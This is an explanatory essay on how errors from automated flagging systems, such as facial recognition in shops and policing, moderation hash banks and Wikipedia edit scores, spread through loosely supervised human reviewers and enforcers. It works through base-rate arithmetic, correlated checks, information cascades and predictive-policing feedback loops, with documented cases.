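# When AI Flags and Loosely Supervised People Act: How Errors Spread and Who Answers for Them

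## How does a machine's flag become an act against a person?

Many organisations have more people, posts or payments to check than anyone could inspect, so they use software to pick out the few that look suspect. Social networks scan uploads for banned material, banks score payments for signs of fraud, and some shops compare customers' faces with pictures of suspected thieves. The software's output is called a *flag*, or an *alert* when it goes to someone at once. Some systems then act automatically, but in many others a person has to delete the post, chase the payment or walk up to the customer. This *enforcer* may be a contract worker, a volunteer or a shop assistant. Enforcers are *loosely supervised* when whoever runs the system does not routinely check, measure or correct their decisions.

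A flag usually involves two organisations. The *supplier* makes or runs the program, and the *deployer* uses it on people. When a supermarket rents a facial-recognition service, the service company is the supplier and the supermarket is the deployer. The enforcer may work for either or neither.

### The steps of the chain

Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with stored pictures, is a useful example because British police have published a definition for nearly every step. The chain starts with data that people supply, in this case a *watchlist*, which is a stored list of people, vehicles or images that a program checks new cases against. Other systems have no list and use patterns drawn from past examples of fraud or abuse.

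The standard for adding someone to a watchlist varies widely. Under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance, police in England and Wales should take all reasonable steps to ensure that a picture shows the intended person and is the most recent or suitable one they have. Facewatch, which supplies shops, describes their standard in *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* as reasonable suspicion of an unlawful act, based on evidence from a witness or camera footage. Biometric Update reported in 2020 that a retailer could add a shoplifter in six key presses and 20 seconds, including confirming that the information was accurate.

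Next the program turns the face in each new camera image into a numerical template and calculates a score for how similar that template is to each one on the list. Somebody has to choose the *threshold*, the score above which the program produces an alert.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the list but also stops more strangers who resemble them, and raising it does the reverse. As long as some innocent people score higher than some listed ones, no threshold eliminates both mistakes. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines a measure for each. If ten listed people pass the camera and nine trigger an alert, the true recognition rate is 90%. If one unlisted person in every 1,000 passers-by triggers an alert, the false alert rate is 0.1%, the maximum expected in most settings under the College's *Key performance metrics* (2022) guidance. Whether most alerts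 are right also depends on how rare listed people are in the crowd. Officers can identify a false alert by checking it, but nobody knows how many wanted people went by unnoticed, so forces have to test for misses by putting their own staff on a test list and sending them through the crowd.

Choosing a threshold is a policy decision, and it can be contentious. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that the force settled on a threshold of 55 after a scientific adviser told it that going down to 51 would bring 1.7% more identifications and 0.23% more false alarms, a gain not necessarily worth having. The smaller percentage can mean more people, because anyone who walks past can set off a false alarm, while only the few who are wanted can be correctly identified. National police chiefs chose to keep a lower threshold for a different system, which searches custody photographs after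 a crime. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the chiefs raised the threshold in 2024, after tests showed more wrong suggestions for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

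After the threshold, a person called a *reviewer* may check the flag before anyone acts on it. In a police deployment, an operator and an officer on the street assess the alert together, allowing for things like poor light or a lowered head, and the officer decides whether to approach. The government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, describes this step only as an officer comparing two images. According to Facewatch, shops that use its system have two human checks. Someone verifies each match before the alert goes out, as SecurityBrief UK reports, and the shop worker who receives the alert can delete it by clicking "no match". On a social network there may be no reviewer, because the software removes some posts outright and passes only others to a person.

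The enforcer then acts or decides not to. When Facewatch alerts a shop, it leaves the response to the retailer's own procedure. Responses can range from doing nothing to confronting the customer.

The person affected may never find out what happened. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that people are not always aware that an automated system had a part in a decision about them. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a commentary blog post, describes the case of Warren Rajah, a London shopper. Three members of staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket looked from a phone to his face, took his shopping and told him to leave, without giving a reason. The facial recognition system had sent an alert about somebody else. Rajah ended up sending Facewatch his passport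 and a photograph of his face to establish that he was not on any list.

### Who the enforcers are

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who turn a general rule into a decision about the person in front of them, such as police officers, teachers and judges. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) uses his work to explain what a person can add to a program. An official can notice that a case is odd and rethink the rule before deciding. A program applies a boundary fixed by its training, and its makers can correct it only afterwards, if someone tells them about the mistake. When Facebook began to allow pictures of breastfeeding, its moderators had to work out whether a picture still counted if the baby was not feeding. A trained classifier would remove the picture or leave it up without considering that question.

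That is a good reason to want a person at the last step, but it holds only if that person has the time, knowledge and standing to depart from the rule. Lipsky's officials had training and institutional support. The people who act on flags vary widely in how much of either they have. The table outlines the usual position of each kind of person, though particular schemes differ.

| Enforcer | Training | Pay | Information seen | Power to refuse | Who checks them |
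|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract moderator | The platform's rules | Wage | The post and a list of removal policies | Can clear a post, within strict instructions | The employer, with pressure for speed |
| Volunteer | A few lines of instructions | None, or a small prize | A camera feed or a single report | Complete | Often nobody |
| Shop worker | Depends on the shop | Wage | The alert picture and the customer | Can dismiss an alert, within shop procedure | Shop management |
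| Neighbour | None | None | A shared alert or clip | Complete | Nobody |
| Person paid per task | Instructions for the task | Fee per task or result | What the task requires | Can decline and lose the fee | The client, mainly on whether the task is done |
| Outside agency, such as the police | Professional | Salary | Whatever the sender forwards | Can take no action | Its own superiors and the courts |

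The people who are freest to ignore a flag tend to be the least supervised. Neighbours and volunteers can ignore any flag, and hardly anyone checks what they do when they act on one. Moderators have a supervisor, but Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes them ticking boxes against removal policies under pressure to work faster, with responsibility for decisions they have little power over. The police are a special case because they answer to many people, but not to the company whose software sent the report. From that company's position, they too may be loosely supervised.

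### Why organisations build such chains

Volume is the most obvious reason. Facewatch says that its system sent shops more than 500,000 alerts in 2025 and a record 55,462 in May 2026, and those are only the matches left after the program discarded everyone else who came in. *AI triage* is the use of a program to decide which of many cases people will look at, and in what order. It saves labour because most cases never reach a person. Clyde argues that this saving limits what review can achieve, because a company with enough staff to judge every case properly would not need the software. He also points out that before a moderator decides anything, the machine has already decided which posts are suspect and which of those a person will see.

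Speed matters where the suspect is about to leave. Biometric Update quotes Facewatch's chief executive as saying that a shop gets its alert less than two seconds after a known shoplifter enters. Cost matters too, which is a reason to use people who are already there, like shop staff, or who will work for little or nothing.

The remaining reason is reassurance. When the bias in the custody-photograph searches became public, the Home Office replied that there was "human involvement in every step of the process". Facewatch describes its algorithms as a filter, after which "humans take over". Such arrangements are usually said to have a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who must approve or carry out what the program proposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the term as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They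 add that this person need not be effective, so someone who approves every flag unread still counts. They chose this minimal definition because lawmakers tend to use one, though they think it misleading. People also design the program, choose its data and set its limits, and a rule aimed only at the last person overlooks them. Whether someone is "in the loop" also depends on how the task is defined. A lift has no human operator if its task is to move between floors, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor.

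### Two schemes without AI

The human part of these chains is older than the AI part. Around 2010, two schemes asked members of the public to watch security cameras over the internet and report what looked wrong. The watchers raised flags without any program scoring what they saw, and somebody else decided what to do about them.

The Texas Virtual Border Watch Program opened as a permanent website in 2008, with $2 million from the state's governor, Rick Perry. The company BlueServo ran the site for a coalition of border sheriffs. Anyone with an email address could log in, watch live pictures of the Mexican border and press a button to send a report, and the sheriffs decided whether to act on it (Koskela, 2009, *‘Watch the Border 24/7, on Your Couch’*). The only training was a line of text beside each picture. WUSF (2009) quotes one that told viewers to look for "individuals on foot carrying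 backpacks". By then more than 43,000 people had signed up.

The published results do not agree with one another. The coalition's director, Donald Reay, spoke of 200,000 alerts in the first 48 hours. Yet in the news report *Border cameras net 2 million hits, 1 drug bust, 6 illegal entries* he put the first month at 1.89 million hits on the website and about 1,500 emails, which led to a single drug seizure with three arrests. The larger figure probably counted visits. The Texas Tribune (2010) set the 2008 progress reports against the scheme's targets:

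| | Target for 2008 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 200 | 13 |
| Incident reports | 50,000 | 8 |
| Immigration referrals | 4,500 | 6 |
| Arrests | 1,200 | 3 |

The permanent site had been open for only the last part of that year, which excuses some of the gap. But by April 2010 the programme had spent $4 million on 29 cameras and 26 arrests, or about $153,800 an arrest. The governor's office had dropped arrests from the targets and counted cameras, willing landowners and reported sightings instead. The programme then met most of its goals. *The Virtual Watchers* (2016), an essay in The New Inquiry on an art project about the watchers, gives much larger totals of 203,633 volunteers and 5,331 "interdictions", but calls the data on detentions unreliable. It also describes volunteers who mistook animals for people, and one who advised the others, "When in doubt, report!"

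Some sheriffs did not want to take part. Lupe Treviño of Hidalgo County told the Tribune that he lacked the staff to answer hundreds of calls and would not trust untrained observers hundreds of miles away. Koskela, quoted on a UNC Charlotte teaching page, thought that an automated system would probably work better than the website but would "mediate a very different image". If so, the state may have been paying for public participation as well as arrests.

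Internet Eyes, a British business that began in October 2010, had strangers watch shops' cameras for £75 a month, which was less than a shop would pay for a guard. The Register's *Video vigilante site emerges from legal battles* (2010) reports that viewers paid £1.99 a month and competed for a £1,000 monthly prize fund, based on how useful shop owners found their alerts. Each viewer could send only five alerts a month. An alert reached the shop as a text message followed by a picture. Deutsche Welle's *Online privacy* (2010) reports that viewers could not see what happened next, because the site immediately moved them to another camera. The shopkeeper could confront the customer, call the police or do nothing. Shopkeepers could also report viewers who sent false alerts, and those viewers might then lose access to the site. The Texas site, where reports were anonymous, seems to have lacked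 this check on its watchers.

In the scheme's first nine days, more than 1,000 viewers reported over 135 possible incidents. Issues Online's *Crowdsourcing crime prevention* later put the scheme at more than 8,000 subscribers, over 100 locations and around 30 suspicious events a day, or about one for every 270 paying subscribers. (The founder, Tony Morgan, remembered an audience of just over 4,000.) None of these figures shows how many of the reported shoppers had stolen anything. Schneier (2010), in *The Difficulty of Surveillance Crowdsourcing*, expected the scheme to fail because most of what happens in a shop is very boring and viewers had little reason to do more than peek.

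The service also harmed bystanders. A clip of an innocent shopper turned up on YouTube, and the privacy regulator found that the company had not encrypted its video and kept no full record of who had watched what. Out-Law's *CCTV footage-watching website must encrypt streams, says ICO* recounts that the company could not tell which viewer was responsible. By 2016 the service had shrunk to a couple of dozen shops in Brazil and about 240 viewers. Morgan told Toeniskoetter (2016), in *Smile! You’re on camera*, that he hoped to rebuild it with software that would flag suspicious behaviour and show the footage to a subscriber. Viewers would no longer have had to sit through dull footage, so their attention would no longer have limited the number of flags. The shopkeeper would still have had to decide what to do about a customer on a stranger's word.

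### Two separate questions

Public assurances about having a person at the end of the chain tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether that person catches the errors that reach them, which is doubtful if people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. The second is who is accountable for the errors they miss, meaning who must explain the decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An attentive reviewer may catch most errors even if nobody is accountable for the rest, and a company may bear full legal responsibility for a check that catches nothing. The EDPS separates the two questions when it warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, asks whether a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely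 symbolic.

In Rajah's case the staff made the mistake themselves. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher, but said the technology was not at fault because staff had approached the wrong person. The College of Policing, however, counts the human decision as part of a facial-recognition system's accuracy, and by that measure the shop's system failed.

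## How do errors pass from one stage to the next?

If the human decision counts towards a system's accuracy, that accuracy depends on how the mistakes at each stage combine. Much of this is arithmetic, starting with how rare guilty people are among those scanned.

### From a scan to a list of suspects

The *base rate* is the share of scanned people who are guilty. The *detection rate* is the share of guilty people whom the program flags, and the *false flag rate* is the share of innocent people it flags. These two are like the police's true recognition and false alert rates. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, and it can be calculated from the other three rates. It matters most at the enforcer's end of the chain, because an enforcer sees only the flagged cases.

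Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false flag rate f. Guilty people with a flag make up b × d of everyone scanned, and innocent people with a flag make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the guilty share of the two groups together:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a program scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are guilty, and flags 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. It flags 900 guilty people and 9,990 innocent ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%. It still classifies about 99% of people correctly, because it leaves 989,010 innocent people unflagged. A supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate even though about eleven of every twelve people it flags are innocent.

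The program's precision is low mainly because so few of the million people are guilty. If 100,000 of them were guilty, its precision would be 91%. If only ten were guilty, it would produce nine right flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. A trial on a sample with many offenders is therefore a poor guide to how often the flags will be right in an ordinary crowd.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a lie-detector test. Even with a more accurate test than the evidence gave reason to expect, catching eight of the spies meant failing 1,606 people, 1,598 of them loyal. A higher threshold for failing cut the failures to 41 but let eight of the ten spies through. The Council noted that doctors sometimes use imperfect tests to screen for rare conditions, but either those tests are far more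 accurate than the polygraph or doctors have a more accurate follow-up test, which the polygraph lacked. If agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should only start an investigation, not be the basis for action against an employee.

A reviewer is a follow-up test of this kind, and their usefulness depends on how many wrong flags they let through. The table continues the example with two hypothetical reviewers. Both pass 95% of the right flags, but one passes 10% of the wrong flags and the other passes 50%.

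| Stage | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| After the reviewer who passes 10% of wrong flags | 855 | 999 | 46% |
| After the reviewer who passes 50% of wrong flags | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |

The stricter reviewer spares 8,991 innocent people. But more than half of the people who reach the enforcer are still innocent, so an enforcer who assumes that two checks have established guilt will usually be wrong. The reviewer also dismisses 45 guilty people. Together with the 100 the program missed, 145 of the original 1,000 guilty people escape.

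Odds make it easier to follow a case through several stages. Before the scan, the odds that a given person is guilty are 1 to 999. The program is 90 times as likely to flag a guilty person as an innocent one (90% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. The stricter reviewer multiplies them by a further 9.5 (95% against 10%), and the lenient one by only 1.9. A reviewer who passes everything leaves the odds unchanged, however long the review takes.

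Improving the program can reduce wrong flags as much as adding a human reviewer. With a false flag rate of 0.1%, the usual police limit for live facial recognition, the program in the example would produce 999 wrong flags without any review. The same number remained after the stricter reviewer checked 10,890 cases.

### Checks that share the same mistakes

This multiplication is valid only if the reviewer's pass rates hold for the cases the program sends, which are not a random sample of innocent people.

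A reviewer who compares faces might wrongly accept one pair in ten in a training test that pairs photographs of strangers at random. At work, the program sends her the strangers who look most like somebody on the list, perhaps photographed in bad light or at an odd angle, and she might wrongly accept half of them. The strict reviewer and the lenient one in the table could therefore be the same person, measured first in training and then at work.

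Two checks are *independent* here if, among cases with the same true answer, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. The more often the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the program, the less the second check adds. If she accepted every resemblance that had led the program to a wrong flag, all 9,990 wrong flags would go through, even if she looked at each one carefully.

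Recent measurements suggest that using another AI model as the second reviewer gives less protection than it appears to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 questions to nine language models from seven model families. For each question, the models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

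The study converts this overlap into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models of the same sort could not raise it above about 2.6. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss in a different set of ten models, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of the training did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither study tested models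 on police or shop alerts, so the exact figures may not apply there, but both are evidence against treating agreement between models as confirmation.

A second check is more independent of the first when it uses different evidence than when a different person reviews the same evidence. *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes an example. Computers compared travellers' names with the American terrorist watchlist and allowed for misspellings, so they returned many people whose names were only similar to those on the list. Officials could clear some of them by comparing dates of birth. Two people with the same name seldom share a birthday as well, so this check was unlikely to fail in the same cases as the name search, whereas a colleague who reread the two names would have repeated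 the mistake.

What a reviewer hears beforehand can also affect the review. Hospitals that have two nurses check a dose often require them to work separately, because a nurse who knows her colleague's answer is more likely to find the same one. Similarly, a reviewer who receives an alert with a name, an accusation and a high match score knows the system's answer before checking it.

### The wrong person and the wrong list

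GAO distinguished two ways the name search could go wrong. Some travellers were "misidentified" because they resembled someone on the list but were not on it themselves. Others were "mistakenly listed", meaning that the computer had found the right person but that person should not have been on the list. The first is a *match error* and the second is a *listing error*.

Misidentified travellers and mistakenly listed travellers need different remedies. An agency cannot take a misidentified traveller off the list, because the entry is for someone else. It can only record that the traveller is not the listed person, and American agencies began keeping such records to avoid stopping the same people again. A mistakenly listed traveller needs someone to reopen the decision to list them. In 2005 the centre that runs the list completed 112 referrals from people seeking correction and removed 31 mistakenly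 listed people.

Match errors get more public attention, but some complaints have other causes. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) examined about 20,000 requests for correction that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents made between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 were related to the watchlist, and 21 of those were cases of mistaken identity. Officials took 88 people off the list, about four times the number of mistaken identities. They moved another nine to a less restrictive part of the list and left the status of 171 unchanged. These figures cover only people who applied, so the proportions may be different among everyone on the list. The 88 removals were not necessarily all mistakes from the start, because officials also remove people whose circumstances have changed.

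Match accuracy, like the figure Facewatch advertises, doesn't measure listing errors. Suppose 99% of a shop's alerts correctly identify the person in the stored picture, but one entry in five should never have been made. If the wrongly listed people visit as often as the others, only about 79% of alerts concern someone the shop has reason to stop (0.99 × 0.8). A better matching program would make things worse for wrongly listed customers, because it would recognise them more reliably.

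A person who checks the alert when it arrives usually can't catch a wrongful listing either. A shop worker with two pictures can say whether they show the same face, but not whether that person stole anything last month. The "no match" button on a Facewatch alert corrects only match errors. Warren Rajah's passport could show that he was not on the list, but if someone had wrongly listed him, it would only have confirmed the match.

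People affected by a listing error may not know what to contest. US policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the terrorist watchlist, and GAO reports that people are typically unaware of their status. The exception is someone denied boarding because of the No Fly List, who may learn of their listing through the complaints process.

### One wrong entry, many removals

An error in a list does the most damage when a program acts on the list automatically, because each match repeats the mistake. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules. Software reduces each image to a short string of data, called a hash, and looks for the same image elsewhere on the platforms. Depending on the bank, it may delete a match, cover it with a warning or leave it alone.

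In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but at some point a reviewer mistakenly added it to an image bank meant for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 the software removed the post. The matching worked correctly, since every picture the software took down was the one in the bank. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals against its moderation decisions, gives the history in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

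Meta did have a safeguard for this kind of bank, since "two reviewers must agree on one decision" before an image is added, but the image was added anyway. Both reviewers would have looked at the same drawing, which plainly showed police uniforms and violence, and applied the same rules, so their agreement may have been worth much less than two independent judgements.

The more serious failure came afterwards, when reviewers kept reversing removals without the image being taken out of the bank. Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and the software could go on removing other copies. The user who eventually brought the case lost their appeal when Meta wrongly upheld the removal under a different rule from the one it had first used.

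The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers at around the time the post came down, but a month later, when the Board took up the case, nobody had reviewed the image. Meta removed it from the bank only after the Board took up the case, and then reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts. Meta counted the removals but barred the Board from publishing the total, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system.

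The Oversight Board asked Meta to reconsider any banked image with many successful appeals, to limit how long that takes, and to publish rates of wrongly banked content for each policy. Meta accepted the first request in part in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023. It said some banks already had an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of images after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can look again. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of permitted images so that the software doesn't remove them in future. These measures address the fault in the cartoon case because they let successful appeals change the bank as well as the decision on the individual post.

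Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that the banks are one part of a larger system in which a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That can happen, but in the cartoon case the later step was the appeal, which corrected posts only for users who complained and left the source of the error in place.

### Following the previous decision

The cartoon spread through a shared database, but errors can also spread among people who decide separately, as long as each of them can see what the others did. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

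Their model applies easily to shops. Suppose the managers of a row of shops decide one after another whether to ban a man as a thief. He is innocent, but each manager starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely. Each has some private evidence, such as a glimpse of him on camera, which points the right way 70% of the time. Each also knows whether the earlier managers banned him, but not what they saw. A manager whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

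Ann decides first, and bans the man if her evidence is against him. Bob can work out from the ban what Ann's evidence was. If his own evidence is also against the man, he bans him too. If Bob's evidence clears the man, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and Bob tosses a coin to decide.

Carol now sees two bans, and her own evidence clears the man. She reasons as follows:

- If the man were guilty, Ann would have had evidence against him with a probability of 0.7. Bob would then have banned him with a probability of 0.85, which is 0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3. Both bans together have a probability of 0.595.
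- If he were innocent, the corresponding figures would be 0.3 and 0.65, which together make 0.195.
- Evidence that clears him, like Carol's, has a probability of 0.3 if he is guilty and 0.7 if he is innocent. Multiplying this in gives 0.1785 for guilt and 0.1365 for innocence.

Carol still thinks it 57% likely that the man is guilty, so she bans him despite her own evidence. The next manager realises that Carol would have banned the man whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her ban and is in the same position she was. He bans the man too, as does everyone after him. This is an *information cascade*, in which people do best, given what they know, by following earlier decisions and ignoring their own evidence. Thirty bans can rest on what two people saw, even though they may look like overwhelming proof.

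For an innocent man, the chance that the first two managers both ban him is 19.5%, and the chance that both let him in is 59.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the next two managers start over. The chance of a lasting wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 25%. That is only slightly better than one manager acting alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time, even if the line of managers is endless. If eleven managers had shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 8% of the time.

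A program at the start of the line could make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that if the first person to decide has slightly better information than each of the others, everyone else will copy that person immediately. Enforcers who each believe the software is slightly more accurate than their own judgement have the same reason to defer to its flag. If they all did, their error rate would equal the software's, no matter how many enforcers there were.

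The model's even starting odds are a strong assumption when the target behavior is rare. An enforcer who knew that only 8% of flags were right would start with considerable doubt, and it would take several bans to overcome it. But 46% of the flags that pass the stricter reviewer in the earlier example are right, which is close to the model's even odds. An enforcer who doesn't know what share of flags are right may well start near even odds too.

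There is evidence that people behave like this. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites patients who turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused those kidneys, and an experiment in which professional traders followed other people's incorrect choices over their own information. In real cases, people often have other motives too, including the fear of being punished for standing out.

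A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. In the model, even a public announcement less reliable than one manager's private evidence can make people consult their own evidence again. Passing on the evidence along with the decision helps even more, because later managers can then weigh everything that earlier ones saw. If a shared record contains only "banned by nine shops", a reader can't tell how many of the nine had a reason of their own. If it also listed the reasons, the reader could see, for example, that eight shops had simply followed the ninth.

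### Records of where people looked

The mistakes can also get back into the program. Many systems learn from the results of their earlier flags, and enforcers only get results for the cases they look into. If the organisation in the running example retrained its program on the 1,854 cases that the stricter reviewer passed on, and nobody investigated them further, 999 innocent people would be labelled guilty in the data. The 100 guilty people the program never flagged would count as innocent.

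*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police patrols. It distinguishes *reported* incidents, which residents bring to the police, from *discovered* incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

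Their model is an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for one of two neighbourhoods, and the mix of colours represents the recorded crime in each. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the only officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely. If the officer discovers no crime, the urn stays the same.

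Even if the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, patrols may not end up evenly split between them. Each neighbourhood's share settles at a level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely in the long run.

If officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. The number of crimes discovered in each neighbourhood depends on its crime rate multiplied by the number of visits. The slightly higher rate leads to more discoveries, so the model sends more patrols, which discover still more crime. The officers' records are accurate throughout. The error arises because the model uses the number of crimes discovered as a measure of the number committed, without adjusting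 for how often officers visited.

The researchers also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Dividing patrols between the two districts with the most recorded incidents in line with actual drug use would have sent 56.7% to one and 43.3% to the other. The urn ended up sending 100% to the first. Adding crimes reported by residents and weighting them equally reduced the error but did not remove it. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program that several police forces used, its allocations varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the right level.

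The proposed correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents, with a larger share discarded from areas that police visit more often. Suppose areas A and B have the same crime rate, and one patrol in ten discovers a crime in either area. If 900 of every 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 go to B, officers will discover 90 crimes in A and ten in B. The system then discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, matching each area's share of patrols. That leaves nine from each, which correctly indicates equal crime. In the urn model, this means drawing another ball after each discovery and adding the new ball only if the two colours differ.

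With this correction, the urn appeared to settle at the true proportions, and PredPol's allocations fluctuated noisily around them. The method adjusts the program's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the supplier's code. Reports from residents need different treatment, because they come in whether or not a patrol is nearby.

These results come from a simulation, and Ensign and colleagues state their assumptions. The most important is that both discovered and reported crime reflect the true rate in each area. There is considerable evidence that reported crime does not. Without that assumption, the feedback remains but the correction may fail. If officers stop people more readily in one neighbourhood than in another, leaving out a fixed share of the records will not remove the difference.

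The correction also requires a record of how often people looked and found nothing. A police force can get that from its patrol schedule. Neighbours and volunteers report what looks suspicious to them, but usually nobody records the rest of the time they spend watching.

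## Do the people who receive flags catch the machine's mistakes?

Wikipedia keeps a much fuller record of its volunteers' decisions than most schemes do. Its public history shows every edit to an article and whether somebody later undid it, so researchers can see how volunteers handled flagged edits and similar unflagged ones.

### Volunteers on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers check recent edits for vandalism and other damage. They undo, or *revert*, the ones they think are bad. There are too many edits to read them all carefully, so volunteers judge them partly by who made them. People without an account break the rules more often, which makes volunteers suspicious of everyone without one, including people trying to help.

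*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied whether a program's flags reduce this suspicion or add to it. The program gives each edit a score from 0 to 1 for the probability that it is damaging. Edits that score above certain thresholds get a coloured flag meaning "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging". A volunteer sees the flag in a list of recent edits, next to the editor's username (or internet address, if the editor has no account), and decides whether to revert the edit.

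Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so the researchers compared only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold, a method called *regression discontinuity*. If the threshold were 0.50, an edit that scored 0.49 and one that scored 0.51 would be about equally likely to be damaging, but only the second would have a flag. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold must therefore come mostly from the flag. The data came from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020, and the researchers counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

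On the English Wikipedia, the flags raised the chance of a revert from about 6% to 17% at the "maybe damaging" threshold, and from about 25% to 47% at the "likely damaging" one. The table shows the average estimates for different kinds of author.

| Flag | Author | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
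| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, edits by people with no account were more than twice as likely to be reverted as edits with similar scores by account holders. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the flag narrowed the gap from 18 percentage points to about six. This is the evidence that flags can make volunteers fairer. Volunteers had been letting account holders' bad edits through, and the flag drew attention to them. Volunteers reverted more edits from both groups when there was a flag, but the increase was larger for account holders.

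Treating edits with the same score alike also isn't quite fair here, because the program is biased against people without accounts. Their edits are, on average, less likely to be damaging than account holders' edits with the same score.

The study had no independent judgement of which edits were damaging, so it used disputes as a substitute, counting a revert as controversial if a third editor undid it. If volunteers had been obeying the flags blindly, controversial reverts should have become more common above the thresholds. Among reverts of edits by people without accounts, they became slightly less common, falling from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the "very likely damaging" one. This is modest evidence that volunteers were using the flags to find real damage. The measure misses wrongful reverts that nobody undid, and many edits flagged as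 "maybe damaging" come from well-meaning newcomers, who are less likely to stay after a revert.

Less encouragingly, the "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between new and established account holders. It raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for account holders without a profile page, which is a sign of being new, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. At the "very likely damaging" threshold, the flag also had a slightly larger effect on people without accounts than on account holders, but this result is harder to interpret because bots on some editions automatically revert edits at that level. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that flags may replace some of the clues volunteers use and reinforce others.

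### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong score

People can trust a program too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a program's suggestions without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, such as acting on a wrong flag, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a case the program did not flag. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to ignore a program even when it is right, often after seeing it make a mistake.

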